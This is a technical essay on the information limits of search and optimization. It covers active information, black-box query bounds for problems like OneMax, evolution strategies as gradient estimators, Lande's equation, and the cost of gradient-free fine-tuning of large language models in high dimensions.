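In *The Famine of Forte*, Montañez (2016) uses active information to limit the proportion of problems that suit a given algorithm. A gain of b bits is equivalent to sampling blindly from a space 2^b times smaller, and an algorithm can gain b or more bits on at most 2^−b of the problems. Somebody who picks a problem blindly therefore has less than one chance in a million of finding one on which the algorithm gains at least 20 bits. Montañez states that the result applies to someone with no knowledge of the field to guide the choice. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (2019) builds on this framework to argue that a learning algorithm needs some built-in bias to do better than chance.

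*Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (2022) presents methods for estimating active information from repeated runs of an algorithm and for testing whether the algorithm reaches its target more often than chance would explain. One of its examples is the Moran model from population genetics, in which one individual dies and another reproduces at each step.

Chen and Díaz-Pachón (2025), in *Conserved active information*, try to account for what a search loses on other outcomes when it gains on its target. They sum the change in −log₂ of each outcome's probability. They count only two outcomes, hit and miss, where a hit has probability p under a uniform baseline and q under the search. If q is between p and 1 − p, the target becomes easier to hit but the total falls, which they interpret as a redistribution that needs no outside information. If q is above 1 − p, the total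 rises, and they conclude that information must have come from outside.

But the sign of the total depends on how one divides the outcomes. On the 4 × 4 grid, raising the chance of hitting the target from 1/16 to 1/6 lowers the total by 1.2 bits if hit and miss are the only outcomes. If each of the sixteen squares is a separate outcome and the other fifteen share the remaining probability equally, the same search raises the total by 1.1 bits. A lemma in the same paper implies that the total can never fall below a uniform baseline when every square counts separately. The measure therefore can't show whether a search needed outside information unless there is an independent reason to prefer one division.

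Their random walk example is more useful. A walker moves at random around a connected network in which every point has the same number of neighbors. Suppose the target covers a tenth of the network and the walker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting there. After enough steps, the chance that the walker is in the target is about 1 in 10, a gain of 6.6 bits over the starting distribution. Neither selection nor a programmer supplied these bits, and the walk has no gain over a uniform draw.

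Dembski and Marks use "active information" both for the number and for the knowledge somebody has built into a search, and they call the two uses equivalent. The random walk is a counterexample, and so is the 10-bit advantage of 1,024 blind guesses over a single guess. The number is a sound way to report how far a search beats a baseline, provided the baseline, target and number of queries are stated. Explaining why the search beats the baseline takes other evidence, such as the line of code in the weasel program that contains the target phrase.

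## How much can a search learn from one evaluation?

Even when two searches get the same number of tries, one may learn far more from each try than the other. A counting argument limits how much any search can learn. If every evaluation returns one of k possible answers, a search needs at least

log₂(number of possible optima) / log₂ k

evaluations to find the optimum, however cleverly it chooses them.

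### The counting bound

A search that makes no random choices always starts with the same query. Its second query depends only on the first answer, so if each query has k possible answers, there are at most k versions of the second query and k² of the third. The queries form a tree with k branches at each node. Every candidate that could be the optimum has to appear in this tree, and a tree with few levels can't contain them all. Random choices don't help, because a randomized search is a mixture of deterministic ones. If the optimum is drawn at random, the mixture does no better on average than its best member.

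Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, use this argument to prove that the average number of queries is at least ⌈log_k |S|⌉ − 1, where S is the set of candidates and any of them could be the only optimum. They call a problem class's worst-case query count its black-box complexity. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, explains the bound informally by noting that identifying the optimum takes log₂ |S| bits and each answer supplies at most log₂ k of them.

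Suppose the hidden string of zeros and ones from the earlier toy problem has 100 positions, and each evaluation still returns the number that are right. Researchers call this problem OneMax, and *Playing Mastermind With Constant-Size Memory* (2011) points out that it is the board game Mastermind with two colors. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings and 101 possible scores, so an answer is worth at most 6.66 bits and the bound is about 15 evaluations. Most methods need many more:

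| Method | Evaluations | Bits per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | about 2¹⁰⁰ | almost 0 |
| Mutate and select | about 1,070 | 0.09 |
| Flip one random position at a time | about 450 | 0.22 |
| Flip each position in turn | 101 | 1.0 |
| Mastermind strategies | roughly 30 | 3.3 |
| Counting bound | about 15 | 6.7 |
| One gradient | 1 | 100 |

The last column is 100 bits divided by the number of evaluations.

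The bound is only a minimum, and it can be very loose. It assumes that all k answers are equally likely, which is rarely true. If the string works like the combination lock, scoring 1 when it is entirely right and 0 otherwise, k is 2 and the bound is 99 evaluations. But the answer is almost certain to be 0, so the first evaluation provides less than 10⁻²⁸ bits on average. Even the best search has to try about half of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings.

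A less extreme case is a score that counts the correct positions before the first wrong one. There are again 101 possible scores, but the best search needs about 50 evaluations instead of 15. A well-chosen evaluation determines two new positions on average and gives about 2 bits of information.

### What each method wastes

Blind guessing doesn't use the scores of earlier guesses. The simplest mutate-and-select algorithm, known as the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, keeps one string. At each step it copies the string, flips each position of the copy with probability 1/100, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

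If r positions are wrong, the chance that a copy corrects exactly one of them and changes nothing else is r/100 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about r/270. The average wait for an improvement is therefore at most about 270/r evaluations. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) uses this estimate in a short proof that the total number of evaluations for a string of length n grows no faster than n log n. To leading order, the total is e·n·ln n, which is about 1,250 for n = 100. *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (Hwang and Witt, 2019) gives a more exact formula, which puts the total at about 1,070. The last wrong position alone takes about 270 evaluations, a quarter of the run.

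Some of this waste comes from the mutations. About 37 percent of the copies have no flips at all, and another 26 percent have two or more, whose effects often cancel out. Flipping exactly one random position at each step brings the total down to about 450. The rest of the waste occurs because the algorithm keeps no record of failed flips. When flipping a position lowers the score, the algorithm discards the copy and with it the evidence that the position was right, so it may repeat the same flip many times.

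A search that flips the positions in order and keeps each flip that helps never repeats a test, so it needs at most 101 evaluations, one for the starting string and one for each of the 100 positions. Each flip can only raise or lower the score by one, so testing it gives the search 1 bit of information, although a score could carry more than 6 bits.

A searcher can learn more from each evaluation by testing overlapping sets of positions. Suppose the searcher has scored a starting string and divides it into blocks of four positions. For each block, the searcher flips positions 1, 2 and 3 of the starting string, then 1, 2 and 4, then 1, 3 and 4. Each score shows how many of the three flipped positions were wrong. The sum of the three counts includes position 1 three times and each of the others twice, so it is odd exactly when position 1 was wrong. If it was, subtracting 1 from each count leaves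 the number of errors in each pair of the other positions; otherwise the counts already give those numbers. The pair counts then determine which of the other positions were wrong. Three evaluations therefore determine four positions, and the whole string takes at most 77 evaluations, including the final one that submits the answer.

Mastermind strategies get much more information from each score. Doerr recounts that Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed in 1963 that random guesses are enough to identify the string, provided the searcher keeps all the scores and works out which string fits them. Later constructions need about 2n/log₂ n guesses for long strings, or roughly 30 at n = 100. This is still more than the counting bound because most guesses score close to 50. The score of a guess made without any knowledge of the string provides only about 4.4 bits, so a list of guesses fixed in advance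 needs at least 23 guesses.

A single gradient gives all 100 bits of the hidden string. The score has a gradient if each position can hold any number x between 0 and 1, adding x to the score when the hidden digit is 1 and 1 − x when it is 0. The derivative is then +1 for every hidden 1 and −1 for every hidden 0. Computing this gradient takes a few times as much work as computing one score.

An ordinary score can sometimes reveal as much as a gradient. If the positions are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the searcher knows which is worth what, the binary digits of a single score show which positions are right. Droste and colleagues find that this problem takes just under 2 evaluations on average, including the one that submits the answer. So the gradient's advantage comes from the number of different values it can take, and a score has the same advantage if it is detailed enough, which here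 means up to 31 decimal digits.

### What selection can return

Selection throws away most of the detail in a score. If a breeder keeps only the best of N offspring, the choice has N possible outcomes, so each generation provides at most log₂ N bits. Doubling N raises that limit by one bit but doubles the number of evaluations. With 2 offspring per generation, finding the 100-bit string takes at least 100 generations and 200 evaluations. With 1,000 offspring, it takes at least about 10 generations and 10,000 evaluations. Three offspring per generation is the most efficient size, at a maximum of 0.53 bits per evaluation.

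Keeping more than one survivor raises the limit. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 survivors out of 100, so the choice can carry up to 96 bits. But a population can use those bits only if it combines genes from different survivors. In David MacKay's model in *Why have sex?*, a population gains up to about one bit per generation through mutation alone, but with recombination it can gain an amount proportional to the square root of the genome's length.

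Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, prove a limit for every search that learns about the objective only by comparing candidates. Let M be the largest number of points in the search space that are all at least 2ε apart. To get within ε of the optimum with probability 1 − δ, a search needs at least

log₂ M + log₂(1 − δ)

comparisons. The reason is that c yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 2^c different proposals, and a proposal can be close to only one of the M points. If the optimum is equally likely to be at any of them, the chance of success is at most 2^c/M.

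For the 100-bit string, even a search that succeeds only half the time needs at least 99 comparisons. Flipping the positions in turn uses 100, which is nearly optimal for a method that gets one yes-or-no answer per evaluation. The mutate-and-select algorithm gets the same kind of answer but needs about ten times as many comparisons.

A larger population does not remove this inefficiency. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) proves a lower bound of e·n·ln n evaluations, to leading order, for a broad class of evolutionary algorithms with the standard mutation operator. Lehre and Witt (2010), in *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation*, propose a model that helps explain why. In its simplest version, a search can produce a new candidate only by altering one earlier candidate, and it must treat all positions and both digits alike. Doerr notes that such a search can need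 on the order of n log n steps even when the optimum is known. The search cannot choose which positions to flip, so it cannot use that knowledge to construct the optimum directly.

A comparison-based search learns more from each evaluation if it remembers old candidates and ranks each new one among them. The thirtieth candidate can take any of 30 places in the ranking, so its rank provides up to 4.9 bits. Doerr reports that full rankings, like exact scores, are enough to solve OneMax with on the order of n/log n evaluations.

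A search that keeps only one candidate and its exact score can also reach n/log n evaluations. It stores earlier scores in part of the string and uses some evaluations only for that. But *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) shows that a search that has a small memory and sees only rankings, such as simple mutation with selection, needs a number of evaluations at least proportional to n.

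### Halving a distance

Similar limits apply to continuous problems. In the standard test case, the sphere function, a candidate is a point in d dimensions and its loss is the squared distance to the optimum. The simplest evolution strategy, called the (1+1), keeps one point, adds a normally distributed random number to each coordinate, and moves to the new point if its loss is lower.

*Log-Linear Convergence and Optimal Bounds for the (1+1)-ES* describes how the early theory measured such searches by their progress rate, the expected movement toward the optimum in one step. Hans-Georg Beyer worked out progress rates for many evolution strategies. For the simplest one in many dimensions, the calculation is short. Let R be the distance to the optimum and σ the standard deviation of the change in each coordinate. The part of the step that points toward the optimum is σu, where u is a standard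 normal number. Nearly all the rest of the step is sideways, and by Pythagoras it increases the distance by about dσ²/(2R). The net gain is therefore

σu − dσ²/(2R).

Very short steps succeed nearly half the time but gain little, while long ones almost always fail. If failed steps count as zero gain, the average gain is greatest when σ is about 1.22R/d. At that setting, about 27 percent of steps succeed, and the average gain is about 0.2R/d per evaluation. Halving the distance to the optimum takes about 3.4d evaluations, or about 340 in 100 dimensions.

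By the same formula, a search that takes the best of 10 offspring and uses the best step size for that number gains about 1.2R/d per generation. With 100 offspring it gains about 3.1R/d, or 2.7 times as much progress for ten times as many evaluations. This fits Teytaud and Gelly's result that scoring offspring in parallel speeds up a search of this kind at most logarithmically.

These calculations assume that σ shrinks in proportion to the distance to the optimum, which is unknown during the search. In practice, many strategies use the 1/5 rule, which lengthens the steps when more than a fifth of them succeed and shortens them otherwise. Jens Jägersküpper proved in *Algorithmic analysis of a basic evolutionary algorithm for continuous optimization* that with this rule, a number of evaluations proportional to the dimension is necessary and sufficient to halve the error. His proof covers every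 function whose value depends monotonically on the distance from a single optimum.

*Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy to a Critical Point* notes that his guarantee holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the dimension grows, but that it gives no figure for any particular dimension. Akimoto, Auger and Glasmachers (2018) proved the first bounds for the sphere that hold at finite dimension, in *Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces*.

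Halving the distance in every direction divides the volume of the remaining region by 2^d, which takes d bits. This requires about d comparisons, by Teytaud and Gelly's argument. The evolution strategy is therefore within a factor of about 3.4 of the best possible search that gets one yes-or-no answer per evaluation. It is slow in high dimensions mainly because each answer provides at most one bit, so better mutations could not help much. Exact losses provide far more information, and d + 1 of them are enough to locate the optimum of the sphere function. A single gradient is also enough, because it points directly away from the optimum and its length gives the distance.

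### Limits of counting bits

The bounds count only evaluations, not the computation between them. Droste and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network. With 100 points, a search can use 4,950 queries to test every pair, work out the answer, and submit it as query 4,951. But no known method can work out the answer efficiently for every large network.

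The bounds are also of little use for gradients, which Teytaud and Gelly exclude because a list of real numbers with unlimited precision has infinitely many possible values. On a computer, a gradient with a billion 16-bit entries can hold up to 16 billion bits, but it may provide far less information about the optimum.

Many of the entries in a gradient may be redundant. If the loss depends only on the sum of 100 parameters, the gradient is one number repeated 100 times. In the hidden-string example, the score is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere and computing it a second time adds no information.

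Noise can also remove most of the information in a gradient. If each sign in the gradient of the hidden-string example is right only 51 percent of the time, independently of the others, each entry carries about 0.0003 bits. All 100 together carry about 0.03 bits, much less than one reliable yes-or-no answer. Noise makes scores less informative too, so a fair comparison of gradients and scores has to include it in both.

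Finally, a gradient describes the slope at the current point, which may not indicate where the optimum is. Droste and colleagues discuss a "trap" function that scores a string by its number of ones, except that one hidden string scores twice as much as the string of all ones. In a smooth version for 100-bit strings, with a narrow peak at the hidden string, all 100 entries of the gradient are +1 almost everywhere outside the peak. These entries are exact, but they lead to the string of all ones and contain no information about where the peak is.

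## Do mutation and selection follow the gradient?

A search that receives only scores can still estimate the gradient's direction, because a small random change that raises the score is probably a step uphill. Evolution strategies are designed to do this. Several authors have tried to show that natural selection also follows a gradient, and some call selection and gradient descent equivalent.

### The evolution strategy estimator

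Let f be an objective to be raised and θ the list of parameters. An evolution strategy draws a list ε of independent standard normal numbers, one per parameter, and scores the perturbed parameters θ + σε, where σ sets the size of the perturbation. The average score over all possible draws is the smoothed objective,

J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)].

To find its gradient, write x for the perturbed parameters. J is then a weighted average of f(x) over all points x, with weights that follow a bell curve centered on θ. Moving θ changes the weights but not the value of f at any point. The weight on x is proportional to exp(−|x − θ|²/2σ²). Its derivative with respect to θ is the weight itself times (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Therefore

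∇J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε) ε] / σ.

The formula contains no derivative of f, which is why an evolution strategy can use even a count of correct answers. According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the gradient of the smoothed count changes by at most 2/σ² per unit of distance. In practice, a program scores N perturbed copies, computes

g = (1/Nσ) Σ f(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ,

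and adds a small multiple of g to θ.

At the point (1, 2), the function f(x, y) = 3x + y² has a score of 7 and a true gradient of (3, 4). Suppose σ is 0.1 and the program randomly draws the perturbations (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| ε | Score at θ + σε | Score at θ − σε |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7.71 | 6.31 |
| (1, −1) | 6.91 | 7.11 |

The formula gives (73.1, 4.0) from the first column of scores alone. The first number is far too large because both perturbations increased x, so the 7 points that θ already had count as evidence for increasing x. This error cancels over many draws because ε averages to zero. For the same reason, subtracting a constant baseline from every score leaves the expected result unchanged. Subtracting a baseline of 7 changes the two scores to 0.71 and −0.09 and the estimate to (3.1, 4.0).

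Antithetic pairs remove most of the remaining error. The program scores both θ + σε and θ − σε, then multiplies ε by the difference in scores divided by 2σ. Any baseline and the effect of curvature cancel within a pair because each changes both scores by the same amount. The first pair gives (7, 7) and the second gives (−1, 1), which average to exactly (3, 4), though real draws seldom balance this well.

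Ingo Rechenberg's original (1+1) evolution strategy of 1965 had no such estimator. Natural evolution strategies (2008) describe the population by a probability distribution and climb the gradient of its average fitness, using every candidate's score, good or bad. Salimans and colleagues simplified them by keeping σ fixed and moving only the center of the distribution. They also replaced the scores with ranks so that one outlier could not dominate an update. They point out that the same estimator was already known by two names unrelated to biology, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (1992) and zero-order gradient estimation.

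This method keeps little of the original selection. Salimans and colleagues thought it crucial that some perturbed copies do better than the parent. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that even this is unnecessary. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles, scoring 30 perturbed copies per update. Partway through training, almost every copy scored worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving. In so many dimensions, all random perturbations have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared drop and leaves the differences caused by slope. Moving a short distance toward the best of the 30 copies also improved the model, but more slowly than averaging over all of them.

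### When the smoothing matters

With f(θ) as the baseline, each term of the estimator is the change in score divided by σ, times the direction of the perturbation. This quotient is a finite difference, the standard way to approximate a slope from two nearby values. If f is smooth and σ is small enough, J and f have nearly the same gradient, and an evolution strategy is a randomized finite-difference method.

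A larger σ can change which peak the search climbs. Suppose the objective depends on one parameter and has two bell-shaped peaks far apart, one of height 2 and width 0.1, the other of height 1 and width 1. After smoothing with σ = 0.05, the narrow peak is still higher, at 1.79 against 1.00. With σ = 0.5, the broad peak is higher, at 0.89 against 0.39.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, argue that evolution strategies move toward regions where perturbations do little harm. They first compared evolution strategies with finite differences on landscapes with two parameters. On a hill with a hole of zero fitness at its top, an evolution strategy with perturbations of size σ = 0.16 settled in the middle of the hole, because most of its perturbed copies then landed on the high ground around it. With σ = 0.002 it stopped at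 the edge, as finite differences did. On a rising path that steadily narrowed, a σ of 0.12 kept the strategy from getting far, while finite differences followed the path to the end. On a slope interrupted by a flat gap of zero fitness, the strategy crossed with σ = 0.18, but only when there was high ground on the other side. Finite differences with momentum, which keeps part of each previous step, crossed whether or not there was high ground there.

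Another test used networks with about 167,000 weights that made a simulated humanoid walk. Three methods had each produced ten networks of similar skill: an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm that kept the best 5 percent of each generation, and a reinforcement learning method that uses backpropagation. After random perturbations with σ = 0.02, the networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than the others.

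This shows that the trained networks do differ, but smoothing may not be the whole reason. A network with larger weights loses less performance from a perturbation of fixed size, and Salimans and colleagues shrink the weights during training to keep them from outgrowing the perturbations. The backpropagation method also produced more robust networks than the genetic algorithm, although it never perturbs weights at random.

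The preference itself has better theoretical support. For small σ, the smoothed objective is approximately f plus σ²/2 times the sum of f's curvatures along all the parameters, so a sharp peak loses more height than a flat one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a matching result in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*. For convex and sufficiently smooth losses, the standard method with two evaluations per step favors, among equally good solutions, those with a small sum of curvatures.

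*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues, 2019) seems to reach the opposite conclusion for networks with many weights. A finite-difference formula divides by the squared length of each perturbation and the evolution strategy does not, but when all the lengths are equal this only rescales the result. If each of d weights is perturbed with standard deviation σ, the length of the whole perturbation is close to σ√d, and its standard deviation approaches σ/√2 as d grows, so the lengths become nearly equal relative to their size. For the humanoid networks, the length is about 8.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.014.

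The two papers use the term "finite differences" differently. Lehman and colleagues use tiny perturbations, while Raisbeck and colleagues give both methods the same perturbations, which may be large. Raisbeck and colleagues prove that the two formulas agree, but note that the shared result approximates the true gradient only if σ is small. Whether a perturbation of length 8.2 is small depends on the network. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) show that the update converges to the true gradient as d grows if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, so that the total length of the perturbation goes to zero. Their result covers a broad class of objectives, including some with jumps.

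Raisbeck and colleagues doubted that an evolution strategy could work well with a σ too large to approximate the true gradient. The Sudoku experiment used a σ of 0.001, which makes each perturbation about 84 units long. Values of σ four to ten times smaller, at which some copies did beat the parent, led to much less progress. But when Dailey and colleagues scored the same 300 directions at different distances, the directions that did relatively well at long range usually did so at short range too. This suggests that scores from the large perturbations still reflected the local slope, and that the larger size helped mainly by making differences in score stand out from the noise.

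### Lande's equation

Biologists had a gradient law for selection long before anyone trained large networks. Russell Lande's equation from the 1970s, which Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, cites against the idea that evolution is inherently gradient-free, is

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄.

Here z̄ is the list of average trait values in a population, Δz̄ is its change in one generation, and W̄ is the population's mean fitness. G is the matrix of genetic variances and covariances. Its diagonal entries measure how much heritable variation each trait has, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much each pair of traits varies together.

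For an asexual population whose offspring inherit everything, the equation follows from the calculation used for the evolution strategy. Selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. If the traits are normally distributed, mean fitness is a smoothed objective, and the population serves as the perturbed copies. Differentiating the bell curve as before shows that the covariance equals G times the gradient of ln W̄. The logarithm appears because only relative fitness matters, so doubling everyone's number of offspring doesn't affect how the traits change. If all traits vary equally and independently, with variance σ², the population takes the same step as an evolution strategy with infinitely many copies and a learning rate of σ²/W̄.

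Real traits are usually correlated, so G can turn the population away from the steepest direction. Suppose selection on a population of birds favors longer, shallower bills, with a gradient of (0.1, −0.05) for length and depth. Let both traits have variance 1 and covariance 0.8. The change is (0.06, 0.03), so bills get longer but also deeper, despite selection for shallower ones. Mean fitness still rises, but by less than if the traits varied independently.

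### From mutations to gradient steps

The equation describes a population that already varies. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, start from a single network. At each step they add a normal random number with variance σ² to each weight. They keep the change if the loss U does not rise. If U rises by ΔU, they keep the change with probability exp(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection. This is the Metropolis rule from physics.

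For small mutations, the average movement per step is −(βσ²/2)∇U, with random noise of variance σ² in each weight. Each mutation can be paired with its mirror image, so that one goes downhill and the other uphill. The two would cancel if the rule always accepted both, but it sometimes rejects the uphill one, slightly more often on steeper slopes, which leaves a small average movement downhill. If the rule never accepts an increase in loss, the average step still follows the gradient downhill, but its length is σ/√(2π) however steep the slope is.

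Whitelam and colleagues conclude that their scheme, averaged over independent runs, is equivalent to gradient descent, and their simulations show close agreement for small but finite mutations. The equivalence holds for a single step from a common starting point. Over many steps with finite β, however, the runs scatter, and unless the loss is quadratic, the average slope at the scattered points differs from the slope at their average position. The strict rule avoids this problem because covering a fixed distance takes a number of steps proportional to 1/σ, and each step adds noise with variance proportional to σ², so the total noise vanishes as mutations shrink.

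Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, use a model from population genetics in which mutations are rare and selection is strong, so each mutation succeeds or fails on its own. The corresponding algorithms score random changes separately and keep the best. This excludes evolution strategies, which combine many scores. They compare these algorithms with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a small random batch of the data. If both methods use the same batch, the best of N random changes approaches the SGD step as N goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero. Within a small enough radius the objective is nearly linear, so the best reachable point lies straight uphill, and with enough random changes one will land near it. The proof sets the search radius equal to the length of the SGD step, so it shows only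 that the directions match.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, covers far more methods with one formula,

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

The force f is typically the gradient of performance. The metric M is a matrix that rescales f, b covers momentum and other changes not driven directly by performance, and ξ is noise. In Lande's equation, M is the covariance matrix. In Newton's method, which uses second derivatives to choose its steps, M is the inverse of the curvature matrix. In the optimizer Adam, M is adaptive and b includes a momentum term.

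The formula comes from the Price equation, which splits any change in an average into a part due to changing frequencies and a part due to changes in the individuals. The Price equation is true by definition, and Frank calls the law "simply a notational partition of change." It therefore also holds for a population that changes only by luck. If short birds leave more offspring one year, the formula shows a force toward shortness, whether or not being short helped them. The formula is useful for seeing which parts two algorithms share, but it is consistent with any outcome.

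Grimmer, a philosopher, objects that the formula can be used to classify an optimizer but not to identify which evolutionary process would produce it, and that Frank adds the noise only to complete the law. He also criticizes the other two derivations. The Metropolis rule and its temperature come from statistical physics, so biologists can learn nothing from them about how populations drift. Kucharavy and colleagues use population genetics, but their method treats all directions alike, so it cannot reproduce the effect of a covariance matrix.

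His own derivation starts with an asexual population of continuous genotypes. In each generation, selection multiplies the number of individuals at each genotype by their fitness, and mutation then adds a variance of μ² in each direction. If a lineage is normally distributed with a small covariance matrix V, selection moves its mean by V times the gradient of log fitness. The descendants of one individual begin with no variance, so selection can't move their mean at first. Their variance then grows to μ², 2μ² and 3μ² over the next three generations, and if the gradient is constant, the mean's steps grow in proportion.

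Eventually the lineage becomes too spread out for the approximation to hold. Grimmer then follows only a randomly chosen part of it, whose mean differs from the mean of the whole by a random amount. The variance of this shift must equal the variance he removes. To keep V constant, for instance, he must remove the μ² that mutation adds each generation, so the mean also drifts with variance μ² per generation. With exactly this noise added, SGD and several versions of Newton's method become simulations of evolving lineages. Adam does too, but only with a modified momentum term.

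This is the most complete of the derivations because the noise follows from the model and V appears in the result. Without mutation, the inverse of V grows each generation by the curvature of log fitness around a peak. Variation therefore shrinks fastest in the most sharply curved directions, producing the rescaling that Newton's method computes directly. But ordinary training does not add the required noise, and even if it did, one run would represent only one lineage. Recovering the whole population takes many runs, each weighted by the fitness it accumulates.

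### How much "equivalent" covers

SGD's noise comes from the choice of training examples and has a structure that random mutations lack. Suppose every example pushes two weights by the same amount, some up and some down, with an average push of zero. SGD then always moves the two weights together, whereas mutations accepted under the Metropolis rule with the full loss let them wander independently. Scoring mutations on the same batches, as Kucharavy and colleagues do, restores part of the correlation. Grimmer's model can also restore part of it, because it lets the environment change between generations, but it adds drift unrelated to the examples.

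Step sizes differ too. Gradient descent takes steps proportional to the slope, while the strict version of the Metropolis rule ignores steepness and Lande's equation uses the slope of log fitness. Adam and other popular optimizers also rescale their steps and still count as gradient methods, so one could argue that all these processes are "equivalent" in a broad sense. But people choose between these optimizers because the differences matter. Adam often trains a network much faster than plain SGD, so we can predict little about a method's performance from knowing that it is equivalent in this sense.

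The proofs also assume very small steps. With larger mutations, selection responds to curvature, because it depends on fitness at the point the mutation reaches. A gradient step depends only on the slope at its starting point, and much of gradient descent's practical value comes from working with fairly large steps.

If mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so any nonzero average step must point along the gradient or directly against it. This is true of nearly any local search that uses only scores, including one that keeps the worse of two candidates and so moves downhill. Showing that a method follows the gradient on average is therefore very weak evidence that it is a good optimizer.

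The derivations also don't show how many evaluations it takes to find the gradient's direction. Whitelam and colleagues average over many runs, and the others assume an infinite population or don't specify its size. The number can be large because a random direction is rarely close to the gradient when there are many dimensions. A formula from Kucharavy and colleagues puts about 15 percent of random directions within 45 degrees of the gradient in three dimensions, but only about 7 in 10¹⁷ in 100 dimensions. Averaging many poor directions takes far fewer evaluations than waiting for a good one, but it still takes many.

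## How much does it cost to search without gradients in high dimensions?

In the worst case, a search that uses only scores needs about d evaluations to make as much progress as one gradient step in d dimensions. A gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so for a model with 7 billion parameters the search would need more than 2 billion times as much computation. Yet Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy to raise a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Sudoku from 2.5 to 69.5 percent, scoring only 30 perturbed copies per update. The worst case assumes that the objective curves about equally in every direction, which seems very far from true for pretrained language models.

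### The direction of one update

The method of Qiu and colleagues normalizes the scores before averaging. It subtracts the mean score of the N copies and divides by their standard deviation. If Zᵢ is the normalized score of copy i and α sets the step size, the update is

Δθ = (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ.

Dailey and colleagues split this update into a signal, the part along the true gradient, and noise, the part at right angles to it. Each perturbation εᵢ has a component uᵢ along the gradient, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a sideways component in the other d − 1 dimensions. If the objective is linear over the range of the perturbations, a copy's score depends only on uᵢ, and Zᵢ is approximately uᵢ. The copy then contributes uᵢ² along the gradient, which averages 1, so the expected signal is α regardless of the number of copies.

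Sideways, each copy contributes a random vector with an average squared length of d − 1. The N vectors point in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add up, and averaging them leaves noise of length

α√((d − 1)/N).

The cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient is therefore about √(N/(N + d)). For N = 30 and d = 7 billion, this is about 0.00007, so the model moves about 15,000 units perpendicular to the gradient for every unit along it. A million copies per update would raise the cosine only to 0.012, and reaching 0.5 would take 2.3 billion.

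If nothing pulls the weights back, the noise from successive updates moves them sideways in a random walk, and after T updates the squared distance from the start is α²Td/N. For a 4-billion-parameter model, this predicts a distance of 87 after 100 updates, which is what *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* measured. GRPO moved the same model's weights a distance of only 1.0 and reached nearly the same accuracy.

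### How curvature turns noise into a cost

On a linear objective, the sideways movement would do no harm. Near a peak, however, the objective curves downward, and moving sideways lowers the score. Let g be the gradient and Q the matrix of downward curvatures, which is the table of second derivatives with the signs reversed. The trace of Q, written tr Q, is the sum of the curvatures in all d directions. By the calculation of Dailey and colleagues, if the scores contain no noise, one update changes the objective by about

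α|g| − (α²/2N) tr Q

on average. The gain grows with α and the loss with α², so the best step size is N|g|/tr Q, which gives a net gain of N|g|²/(2 tr Q).

Gradient ascent has no sideways noise and only needs to avoid overshooting. If the largest curvature is λ, a step of g/λ gains at least |g|²/(2λ). Matching that gain takes the evolution strategy tr Q/(Nλ) updates with N evaluations each, or

tr Q/λ

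evaluations in total. The population size cancels out because doubling N doubles both the best step size and the number of evaluations per update. (This stops being true once N approaches tr Q/λ, because the evolution strategy then overshoots too.) If the curvature is the same in every direction, tr Q equals dλ and one gradient step is worth d evaluations.

Theorems about convex problems give the same factor of d under more general conditions. Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny's *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (2017) analyzes a method that estimates the slope along one random direction from two exact evaluations, then steps along that direction. If the curvature never exceeds L and the search starts at a distance R from the optimum, the error after T steps is at most on the order of dLR²/T. The bound for gradient descent is the same without the d.

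*Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2015) shows that a cleverer method can't avoid the factor of d in problems where each evaluation uses a random sample of data. The paper lets the method score two points on the same sample, which cancels most of the sampling noise. The error after T steps is then proportional to √(d/T), compared with 1/√T for stochastic gradients, so reaching a given error takes d times as many steps. In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant or logarithmic factor.

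The gap is wider if every evaluation has its own independent noise. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) studied this case in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* for strongly convex objectives, which curve upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction. With noisy gradients whose total error is bounded, the error remaining after T queries falls in proportion to 1/T, but with noisy scores in d dimensions it can't fall faster than √(d/T) in the worst case. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 × d with scores.

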